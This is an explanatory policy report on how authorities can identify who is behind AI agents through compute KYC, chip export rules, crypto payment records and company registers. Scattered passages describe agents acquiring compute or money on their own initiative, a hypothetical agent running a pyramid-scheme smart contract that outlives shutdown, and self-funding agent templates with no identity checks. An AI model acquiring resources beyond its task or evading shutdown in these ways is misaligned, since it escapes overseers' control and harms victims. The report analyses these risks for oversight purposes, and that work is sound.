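Faster requests are of little use if the customer gave the provider a false name. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer", and several people have proposed the same for computing. A US executive order of January 2021 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers, mainly because of cyberattacks, and Microsoft later suggested similar checks for AI. Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea into a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

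Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the total computation a customer has bought. Under the scheme, customers would have to identify themselves before their total crossed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A customer would supply its incorporation papers, the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), the purpose of the work, and details of anyone to whom it sublet the capacity. The provider would check these against government registers and report high-risk cases.

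The stated purpose is the hardest part to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim also expected some customers to split their work among several providers to stay under the threshold. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

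A footnote in the paper says the customer might itself be an AI agent trying to acquire more computing capacity, and recommends checking that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. The check is sensible, but the scheme would rarely apply it to an agent. The threshold is for training, and the paper leaves aside the computing used to run finished models, which is what an agent needs. The scheme would therefore identify the developer of the furniture maker's model but not the furniture maker.

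### What became of the 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader rule that would require American companies renting out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account, however small. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the proposal also dealt with foreign resellers of American services and would require providers to report dealings with foreigners who were training large AI models.

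Industry groups objected. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. i2Coalition's objection looks fair, because many firms can stand between a data centre and a user.

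The Commerce Department's proposed rule requiring identity checks on cloud customers seems to have stalled. The last event in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) is the close of comments on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the newer of the two executive orders behind the rule, but the older order, which he had signed himself, called for the identity checks.

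If the rule had taken effect, American providers would hold a verified name for each foreign account, which would help an investigator who already had an internet address. Commerce would have received descriptions of how providers check their customers, but not a list of the customers. The furniture maker's agent would not have triggered a report, because running an agent isn't training a model.

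### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has since got further by regulating chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but for several years appeared able to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began to close this gap in January 2026 with a rule that required certain foreign buyers of chips to screen their remote users. It also required applicants for export licences to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

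A much wider rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

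The rule covers capacity that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, and it adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip exporters to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the operator won't answer, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. Data centre operators may also need to learn about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

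As a result, a chip supplier subject to US law will hold some information about users of a data centre in Malaysia. The US government will be able to ask for it without a treaty, since the data centre has to provide it to get the chips. France could not easily do the same, because it doesn't control the supply of anything data centres need as much.

The rule will reveal much less about agents. It is mainly about whether a customer belongs to a company from one of the listed countries, and the furniture maker does not. For a Chinese company above the threshold, the records should show who has access to how much capacity, but no one is required to record what software the company runs. The threshold is also very high for an agent. A server with eight H100s can run a fairly large model, and 750 chips would fill more than 90 such servers. An agent that uses somebody else's model through an API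 needs no chips of its own.

It is too early to know how good the records will be. Operators already serving the listed companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. There may also be a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, and had supported a bill to give it the power it now appears to claim.

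Host countries are starting to collect records of their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. With those disclosures, Malaysia should be able to work out how much computing capacity it has on its territory, but not who is using it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

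In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic was unable to treat its users differently according to their nationality.

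Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everybody because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Amazon Web Services, through which some customers use Anthropic's models, confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

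Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says a targeted order became a blanket shutdown because of gaps in identity verification. That is fair, but the order was also exceptionally hard to follow. Anthropic presumably had a billing address or company name for most paying customers, but neither shows a person's nationality. A German engineer living in Ohio, for example, has an American address. With a few weeks' notice, the company could perhaps have collected passports, though its users would have lost some privacy.

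Agents would have made the order even harder to apply. A purchasing agent has no nationality, so somebody would have to decide whose nationality to check: that of the firm that operates it, the employee who set it up or the people who read its output. An identity scheme for agents would need a rule for this before an urgent order arrives. Otherwise a provider may again have to choose between ignoring the order and cutting off everyone.

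### If a few companies run most of the servers

A few companies supply most of the world's cloud computing, so the problem may be less serious than it sounds. Egan and Heim name Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among those offering the most advanced capacity. If nearly every agent runs on one of these companies' machines or calls a model that runs on them, somebody can already see most of what agents do.

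For very large operations this seems mostly right. Anyone running thousands of agents on the best models will have a large bill, and the company billing them will know whom it is charging. Concentration also leaves an investigator with fewer companies to approach. For example, Microsoft was the obvious company to ask about the wiki traces that led to Azure.

A cloud provider has a customer's account details and a record of how much computing they use, but it may not know that the customer is running an agent. It can close an account, but *Governing Through the Cloud* finds that providers can't currently cut off a particular model without looking inside the customer's software. An agent whose holdings are spread over three providers will look small to each of them. Because most of the largest providers are American, the concentration of the cloud market helps the US government far more than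 it helps France or Australia. So there is good reason to expect that a record exists somewhere, but much less reason to expect that the authority that needs it can find it and get it in time.

### Computing capacity rented from strangers

The assumption of a few large providers fails most clearly in decentralised computing markets, which are networks where many separate owners rent out their machines, usually for crypto tokens. Software matches the owners with customers, so there may be no central company that keeps customer records as a cloud provider does. A government could find one of the machines and question its owner, but the owner might know only that the network had sent the machine some work.

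Nobody knows how much capacity these markets have. io.net, one of the better-known networks, lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu reports that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, depending on the measure. Some gap is normal, since any rental market has more machines registered than in use. But io.net's total also includes devices that registered long ago and others left over from 2024, when fake sign-ups flooded the network. No independent body checks such figures. A regulator relying on the registered total could overestimate the active network by a factor of about 47 to 160.

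The markets are probably still small. Bittensor, another network, had revenue of $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, while IREN's contract with Microsoft alone is worth $9.7 billion. But these networks can handle large jobs. Early in 2026, more than 70 independent operators on Bittensor jointly trained a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which matched commercially used open models on standard tests. Running an agent takes far less capacity than training such a model. A government trying to learn about a customer on one of these networks may find the payment record most useful, because tokens often move on a public blockchain.

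## What do cryptocurrency records show about an agent's money?

On most public blockchains, anyone in any country can look up an address and read its balance and every payment to or from it, without a court order or a treaty. A French official who has the address of the furniture maker's stablecoin wallet can check it as easily as the firm's bookkeeper. By comparison, requests for foreign evidence take about ten months on average. But the official can't learn from the blockchain who controls the wallet, or even whether a person or a program does.

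### Keys, wallets and stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Spending from an address requires signing the payment with the address's private key, a long secret number. The computers check mathematically that the signature matches the address, then add the payment to the ledger. The key works the same way whether a person or a program uses it.

A wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys. Many people leave their keys with a crypto service provider, a business that exchanges, transfers or keeps crypto-assets for customers. In a self-hosted wallet, the user controls the keys without a company in between. Agents can use either kind. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that keep wallets for their customers' agents and top them up from one central fund. The blockchain then shows one address paying hundreds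 of others, and only the platform knows which customer's agent uses each one.

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins because they need predictable prices, according to Wu. A typical issuer takes in dollars, creates the same number of coins, holds the dollars in reserve and buys the coins back on request. The total value of stablecoins reached $316 billion in October 2025, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Issuers identify the customers who buy coins from them or redeem them. Between purchase and redemption, the coins can change owners any number of times, and the issuer can follow them from address to address without knowing whose addresses they are.

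### How agents pay

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* separates purchases an agent makes on somebody's behalf, which look like ordinary online shopping, from the very small payments one program makes to another for a piece of data or a few seconds of computing. Cards work well enough for the first kind, such as a load of timber, but their fees make them impractical for the second. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite a standard online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so if the furniture maker's agent paid one cent for a single timber price, the fee would be about 30 times the purchase.

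x402 is the most widely used system for these small payments. The American companies Coinbase and Cloudflare developed it, and it launched in May 2025. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and the web's long-unused error code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation for that amount. A third party called a facilitator checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The seller then delivers. The blockchain keeps the addresses of buyer, seller and facilitator, the amount and the time, but no record of what the agent bought, because that part of the exchange took place on the web.

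A project called Conway offers a template for agents that must earn enough to keep running. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, from the crypto news site Bankless, an agent built from the template, called the Automaton, checks its wallet at regular intervals. It spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway also offers a cloud service where agents can pay for servers and AI models in stablecoins, with no account or identity check. Those are the project's claims, and Bankless says nobody has yet verified that the service works at any meaningful scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the whole direction, arguing that it lengthens the feedback loop between humans and AI.

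An authority investigating an Automaton would have no cloud provider's customer file, which is usually the best place to find a name. But the agent's stablecoin income and server payments would be on a public ledger, so an official could see in close to real time whether the agent was growing. If Conway collects its fees at a known address, an analyst could also list every wallet that pays it.

### How much agents spend

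The hundreds of millions of agent transactions that promoters like to cite add up to relatively little money. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for x402 over the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on blockchains, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that were trading with themselves. a16z crypto invests in this industry, so it had little reason to understate the total.

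Two academic teams, Ling and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, have since made their own counts. Hodge (2026) made another in *Who's Actually Paying?* for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, and Visa commissioned one from the data firm Artemis.

| Count | What it covers | Total settled through x402 | What remains after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Not given in Visa's summary | $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments |
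| Ling and colleagues | The Base blockchain, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | $44.1 million in 136.7 million payments | Between $0.19 million and $20.3 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days, collected in August 2026 | $0.64 million in 11.6 million payments | No estimate |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like agents |

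Visa's totals imply an average payment of about 14 cents, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't fit those totals. A later update raised the filtered total to $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for about 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

The number of transactions is a poor guide to independent purchases because it is cheap to inflate. Since the facilitator pays the network fee, an operator can send money back and forth between its own wallets at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. They found that 54% of the money moved from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Of the rest, they could trace only $187,861 to a service listed in x402's main catalogue. The true figure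 for independent purchases lies between that and $20.3 million, and even the higher amount is less than 0.01% of the stablecoins in existence.

These counts cover only x402. They exclude ordinary stablecoin transfers, such as a payment from the furniture maker's agent to a supplier, and trades that agents make on crypto exchanges. So it would be wrong to conclude from them that agents hold or spend almost nothing. But the counts do show that an authority shouldn't use the industry's transaction figures to measure how many agents have money.

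### One payment and three sets of records

Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends $2,000 in stablecoins to a hinge supplier in Singapore. How much anyone can learn about the payment depends mainly on who keeps the two wallets. The Travel Rule requires crypto service providers to send details of the sender and recipient with a transfer, much as banks must.

If both firms keep their coins with regulated providers, the French provider has already verified the furniture maker's identity, and the Singaporean provider has verified the supplier's. The French provider sends the required details with the payment, so both providers know who paid whom. The public sees two addresses, and the authorities see no more than the public does until they question a provider or a provider reports the payment as suspicious. Even then, the name on file is the furniture maker's, because the Travel Rule doesn't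 require anyone to record that an agent gave the order.

(If the two firms happened to use the same provider, the payment would probably not appear on the blockchain at all. FATF notes that providers mostly settle transfers between their own customers in their internal books.)

If the supplier has a self-hosted wallet, there is no company at the other end to receive the details. Under FATF's guidance, the French provider should still collect the supplier's name, but it has to get that name from its own customer. The provider therefore has solid evidence of who sent the money, but only its customer's word for who received it. Like anyone else, it can watch the coins move on from the supplier's address. Some countries require further checks when a payment looks risky.

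If both wallets are self-hosted, the Travel Rule doesn't apply, because FATF's standards place duties on intermediaries and this payment has none. The blockchain shows that one address sent $2,000 to another, but not who owns them. The stablecoin's issuer can see the same transfer, and it has a firm's name only if that firm bought coins from it directly. No business has handled the payment for a customer, so none has a duty to report it as suspicious. The furniture maker presumably has an invoice, but an official could ask for it only after connecting the wallet to the furniture maker in some other way.

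### Where the Travel Rule applies

A name can travel with a payment only if the providers at both ends follow the Travel Rule. In a survey published in July, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions (83%) had passed a Travel Rule law, up from 73% in the 2025 survey. Part of that rise reflects fewer replies, since the number of jurisdictions with a law grew only from 85 to 91. France, Japan and Singapore have such a law, while Argentina and Cambodia told FATF they had none.

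Of the 91 jurisdictions that had passed the law, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over the rule. FATF attributes this to many of the laws being new, which is probably right, but nobody has yet tested how complete the providers' records are in those 55. El Khoury (2025), a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, says in *Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime* that delays in applying the rule already make it harder to identify the parties to cross-border transfers in time.

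Offshore providers, which serve customers in countries where they have no office, are another problem. Some hold accounts at licensed providers while posing as ordinary retail customers. The licensed provider's file then contains only that one customer's name, and only the offshore firm, if anyone, knows whose money is passing through. About a third of the jurisdictions that license providers (39 of 114) now also require certain offshore firms to register. A few also require a local compliance officer with unrestricted access to customer data, which helps authorities a good deal because they can demand records held abroad from someone within their own jurisdiction.

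Governments know much less about transfers between self-hosted wallets. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a rating, 58 considered such transfers high-risk, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess any data on how common they are. FATF once tried to produce a global figure but gave up because the analysis companies' estimates differed too much.

### What tax authorities will exchange

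Tax authorities will soon also receive the names of crypto customers. In 2022 the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation behind most international tax standards, published the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Under it, crypto service providers collect their customers' names, addresses, countries of tax residence and tax numbers. Once a year they send these to the local tax authority, along with each customer's total purchases, sales, swaps and transfers of each crypto-asset. If the customer lives in another participating country, the local authority passes the report on to that country. If the customer is a company, the report may also cover the people who control it, with an exception for active businesses such as the furniture maker.

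The first participants, including the EU's members, the United Kingdom and Japan, began collecting data in January 2026 and are due to exchange them in 2027. Others start in 2028 or later.

Through the framework, France could learn of an account it didn't know existed, which it couldn't do from a blockchain. But tax authorities have nine months after the end of the year to exchange the data, so details of a payment made on 2 January 2026 could arrive as late as 30 September 2027, nearly 21 months later and merged into an annual total. By comparison, OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems within three days. Annual totals are good for checking whether a firm has declared its holdings, but almost useless for noticing that an agent's holdings doubled last week. The framework also relies on providers for its data, so it doesn't cover payments between two self-hosted wallets.

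### Can analysts recognise an agent?

Observers can often tell that software controls a wallet. If a wallet makes a payment every few seconds, day and night, a person isn't making each one. It is harder to tell an AI agent from an ordinary script, such as a trading bot that follows fixed rules. Hodge says the transaction record can't distinguish the two, since a scheduled script and an agent using x402 leave the same trace.

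Hodge's own estimate shows how much depends on guesswork. He counted a wallet as possibly belonging to an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent shops around while a script buys the same thing at the same price. In the filtered data, 7.5% of spending met this test. The share fell to 0.6% when he also required that the pattern last for months and that the wallet either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Hodge admits that the theory may be wrong, because many agents today have a single job and pay one service repeatedly.

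Registers of agents don't help much yet. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in the main one, which records agents on blockchains. Registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims of ownership, and according to Hodge most participants don't declare an owner. A registered wallet may well belong to an agent, but the lack of a registration doesn't show who holds a wallet.

Research on older kinds of bot suggests that analysts can learn quite a lot about a wallet's behaviour but much less about its purpose. *StableAML* (2026) trained a model to spot money-laundering wallets among stablecoin users on Ethereum, but the model wrongly flagged nine arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences between markets. Closer inspection showed that the bots lacked the chains of pass-through transfers typical of launderers. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) sorted bots by how often they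 traded, how much, at what cost, how successfully and in how many assets, but could infer what they were for only indirectly. An observer would need to know a wallet's purpose to judge whether an agent is gathering more than its task requires.

For some purposes the difference between an agent and a script doesn't matter. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software counts as an agent if it can start a transaction on somebody's behalf, and that a simple script with access to a wallet may qualify. That definition works for an official chasing an unpaid debt, but it is too broad for one worried about AI systems that acquire resources on their own initiative, because it can include trading bots whose fixed rules don't let them choose to rent more servers.

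Finding the person behind a wallet takes evidence from outside the blockchain. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* advises investigators to establish who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who profited. Tracing payments can help show who controlled the wallet and who profited, especially where coins reach an exchange that identifies its customers. To learn who configured the agent, investigators need server logs and cloud records, which involve delays. Such work can succeed on a large scale. El Khoury describes a case in which American investigators tracked thousands of wallets used to defraud more than 400 people, and the Justice Department announced the seizure of $225 million in crypto. However, Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told a workshop that a key challenge was linking wallets to real identities quickly enough to stop the money from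 disappearing, The Block reported.

### Is crypto harder to police than other money?

Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives AI agents ways to do harm that bank accounts don't. A bank can refuse a payment, sometimes reverse it, or close the account, and a government can order it to do so. On most blockchains, no company has that control, so it may be impossible to stop a harmful agent from moving its money, or even to connect the money to the agent. Marino and Juels also worry about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when their conditions are met. People who wouldn't trust an anonymous agent to pay them might work for it if a smart contract guaranteed the money.

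The main hypothetical example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which keeps taking victims' money even after somebody switches the agent off. No one has reported such a case, but agents have had expensive accidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send somebody a tip of about $100 and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. Anyone could see the transfer on the blockchain, but no bank could reverse it.

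People often reply that crypto is easier to police than cash, and Marino and Juels concede much of this argument. A public blockchain permanently records every payment, while banknotes leave no trail. Exchanges check identities when people turn coins into ordinary money. Most importantly, many stablecoin issuers can freeze coins without knowing who holds them. The issuer adds an address to a list in the program that runs the coin, and the program then rejects every transfer to or from that address, anywhere in the world. By Hodge's count, 99.6% of the money that has moved through x402 was in the stablecoin USDC, so its American issuer, Circle, could in principle stop almost any wallet that relies on x402.

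Issuers can freeze some cryptocurrencies but not others. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that launched its own dollar stablecoin, advertised as impossible to freeze, after another issuer had frozen more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. In an experiment that Wu cites, researchers gave 36 AI models open-ended choices about money, and the models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases but Bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. These answers to hypothetical questions tell us little about what agents really hold. If agents did behave this way, issuers could freeze the money they use for payments but not their long-term savings.

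An issuer could instead let only approved wallets use its coin. FATF describes a planned Swiss stablecoin of this kind, for which a bank or crypto service provider must first verify each holder. Every agent's wallet would then be linked to an identified person or company. But FATF acknowledges that people with honest reasons for privacy may go elsewhere, and most issuers prefer to block wallets after the fact.

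An AI agent's crypto wallet is better compared with a bank account than with cash, because software can't carry banknotes. Without the wallet, the agent would use a card or a bank account, and a bank would have verified the owner before any money moved. A crypto wallet shows foreign authorities far more about the agent's payments than a bank account does, but far less about its owner. Which matters more depends on who operates the agent. If the operator is a known firm, crypto is arguably an improvement, because the firm can hand over an address and an official can check the balance within minutes, though not whether the firm has other wallets. If the operator is anonymous, authorities can see the payments but may have nobody to question.

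In that situation, a freeze may help reveal who owns the coins, because an owner who wants them back has to contact the issuer and explain whose they are. If the wallet belonged to an agent whose operator had died or abandoned it, probably nobody would contact the issuer, and the authority would have stopped the spending without learning who had started it.

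## What do company registers reveal about who is behind an agent?

Cloud providers and crypto exchanges that check a customer's identity often find that the customer is a company. An AI system can't open an account, sign a contract or own property in its own name, but a company can do all three. If an agent orders timber through a company, the company's name on the invoice identifies only the legal person that bought it. An official who wants to know which human could stop the agent has to find the people behind the company, usually starting with a register.

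An operator can have good reasons to give an agent its own company. Arbel and colleagues expect that people won't want to give agents unlimited access to their bank accounts and will look for a way to restrict them to part of the money. The furniture maker could set up a subsidiary, put €50,000 into it and let the agent buy timber in the subsidiary's name. If the agent ordered ten times too much oak, the supplier could normally claim only what the subsidiary had. The subsidiary's accounts would also help an official by showing the agent's holdings separately from the rest of the firm's.

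The same separation helps people with something to hide. If a shell company holds the agent's account and another company owns the shell, neither company's name leads directly to a person.

### What four registers disclose

The more companies stand between a company and its beneficial owner, the harder it is for an official to identify that owner. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, gives the example of an artisan who sells shoes. If the artisan owns the shoe company directly, an ordinary list of shareholders includes the artisan's name, but if a second company holds the shares, the list shows only that company's name and someone has to trace the chain of ownership to find the artisan.

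Under FATF's Recommendation 24, the international standard, countries should make sure that their authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who is behind a company. Since a revision in 2022, the standard has called for a register of beneficial owners or an equally efficient mechanism. It doesn't require public access, and FATF can enforce it only through evaluations and peer pressure, so countries have ended up with quite different systems.

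| Register | Owners it records | Who can look them up |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Non-American owners of foreign companies that register to do business in a US state | Mainly law enforcement and other authorities |
| EU member states | People with a stake of roughly 25%, or with control by other means | Authorities, businesses checking their customers, and outsiders with a legitimate interest |
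| United Kingdom | People with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or with significant control by other means | Anyone, free of charge |
| Cayman Islands | People with 25% or more, or with control by other means | Authorities and, since 2025, outsiders who can show a legitimate interest |

The United States briefly collected far more than this. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to deal with anonymous shell companies, and from January 2024 the act required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that serves as the American FIU, made the exemption permanent in a final rule announced on 11 August 2026, and said it would delete what Americans had already reported.

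Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the duty to report beneficial owners now covers only certain foreign companies registered in a US state, and only their non-American owners. Oddly, the furniture maker would normally have to name its French owners if it registered its French company to do business in Delaware, but those owners would have nothing to report if they formed a new company there instead.

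State registers reveal little about who is behind an AI agent. According to Arbel and colleagues, Delaware asks a new limited liability company (LLC) for the address of its registered office and the details of a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company. Wyoming asks for the company's name and its registered agent. A French official who traced an AI agent to a Delaware LLC could therefore confirm that the company existed and find an address for contacting it.

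According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, FinCEN's reasons were privacy, the burden on businesses and the availability of ownership information elsewhere. American banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, but an investigator has to find the right bank first, and a company that pays only from a self-hosted wallet may not have one. The National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* points out that the Act is still law, so a later administration could bring reporting back, though it would have to collect any deleted records again.

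Europe still collects company ownership information in its registers but has restricted who can see it. A 2018 EU directive had opened the registers to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that down as a disproportionate intrusion on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive then gave a right of access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners working on financial crime, and required member states to implement this by July 2026. Authorities such as French prosecutors kept their access throughout, so the ruling mattered more for people without official powers. Such people discovered several of the agent incidents of 2026. A volunteer who found a company's name in an agent's messages would now have to apply and explain why they wanted to know who owned it.

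The British register is the easiest to consult. For years nobody checked its entries, so a company could name an owner who didn't exist. Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to verify their identities. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director, which is useful for tracing the people behind an AI agent.

### What to record when no human directs the company

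All these registers are designed on the assumption that the person in control of a company can be found. Under the American definition that Mondaq gives, a beneficial owner is a natural person who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. If software runs the company, the ownership test still works because somebody holds the shares, but the control test may not. The furniture maker's subsidiary might have a director who signs whatever the agent proposes, and the most real influence might belong to a software firm that can change the agent's instructions. Under FATF's standards, banks that can't identify a beneficial owner should record a senior manager instead, but this doesn't help if a program fills that role.

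ACAMS Today sets out a scale of six cases, from an artisan with no company to a company with no human behind it. In one case near the far end, a user asks an agent only to design an appealing shoe. The agent decides that selling the shoe would be a good test of its appeal, so it acquires a company. A human started this process but did not intend to go into business. Knobel calls the article exploratory and says that parts of it sound like science fiction. He suggests that humanless companies may already exist without anyone checking, but gives no example of one.

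Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one verified human, who would be liable if nobody else was. Officials would confirm the person's identity when the company was formed and again whenever it changed hands, because an agent could otherwise buy an existing company. He would also suspend online incorporation until there is a reliable way to detect AI-generated video.

The suspension would force a great many ordinary founders to go to a government office because of a problem that nobody has yet observed. EU law obliges member states to let people form at least private limited companies online, and in Estonia it takes less than two hours. The rest of the proposal would be less of a burden and seems worthwhile even if companies without humans never appear. Someone could still pay a stranger to be the required human, but the stranger would take on a real risk, and an official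 would have a person to question.

A register could also ask directly whether an AI agent can commit the company without human approval, and who is able to stop the agent. Whoever can stop it would often be someone other than the beneficial owner, and in an emergency their name would be the more urgent one to know.

### Could a company have no members at all?

Knobel worries about a human who is remote or fictitious. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, had already suggested that American law might not require a human at all. An LLC's owners are its members, and a private contract called the operating agreement governs how it acts. In Bayern's scheme, a founder forms an LLC whose operating agreement says that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The founder then withdraws. The company is now a legal person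 with no members, run by the software and able to own property, make contracts and go to court. The software could be as simple as a program that holds a deposit until a delivery arrives.

The main objection comes from Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its last member left, partly because statutes such as New York's define an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions. New York's law describes situations in which an LLC survives without members, and Virginia's provides for an LLC that starts with none.

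Bayern adds that the dispute matters less than it seems, because founders could get nearly the same result with companies that own one another, or with members who have agreed in advance not to interfere. One permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state that formed a company to its internal affairs. A US LLC might operate in Germany, but it is unclear how far foreign legal systems would allow novel uses of the form, according to a 2016 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs.

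Bayern seems right that the statutes leave room for argument, and Scherer may still be right about what a judge would do with a memberless LLC. But for an authority trying to find out who is behind an agent, it matters more that operating agreements are private and companies generally don't file them with the state, as Bayern mentions in passing. A memberless LLC would therefore look the same in Delaware's register as an ordinary business. Under the federal rules of 2024, somebody would have had to name an owner or controller, explain why there was none, or lie. The final rule of 2026 removed that requirement.

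### Laws for and against AI-run companies

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The three enacted laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. They probably don't affect Bayern's scheme, because the legal person there is the company and the software has no legal status. An Ohio bill comes closer to affecting it, because it would prohibit AI systems from holding a decision-making role within a company, as Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports.

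Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, have laws that recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members write rules into blockchain programs that carry them out. Arbel and colleagues take these statutes as evidence that the law can already accept digital governance in place of human managers.

Delaware may go further with a draft bill, announced in mid-2026, to create the Artificial Intelligence Company, which an AI agent would manage and which would need no directors or employees. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) says the company would have one member, a person or another company, who would have to give it enough capital. The member would then not be liable for the company's debts except in cases such as fraud or too little capital. A committee of officials would admit companies to a 30-month trial, and each company would have to tell business partners that they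 were dealing with an autonomous entity. The agent would also have to keep a log of its activities, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. The legislature returns in January 2027.

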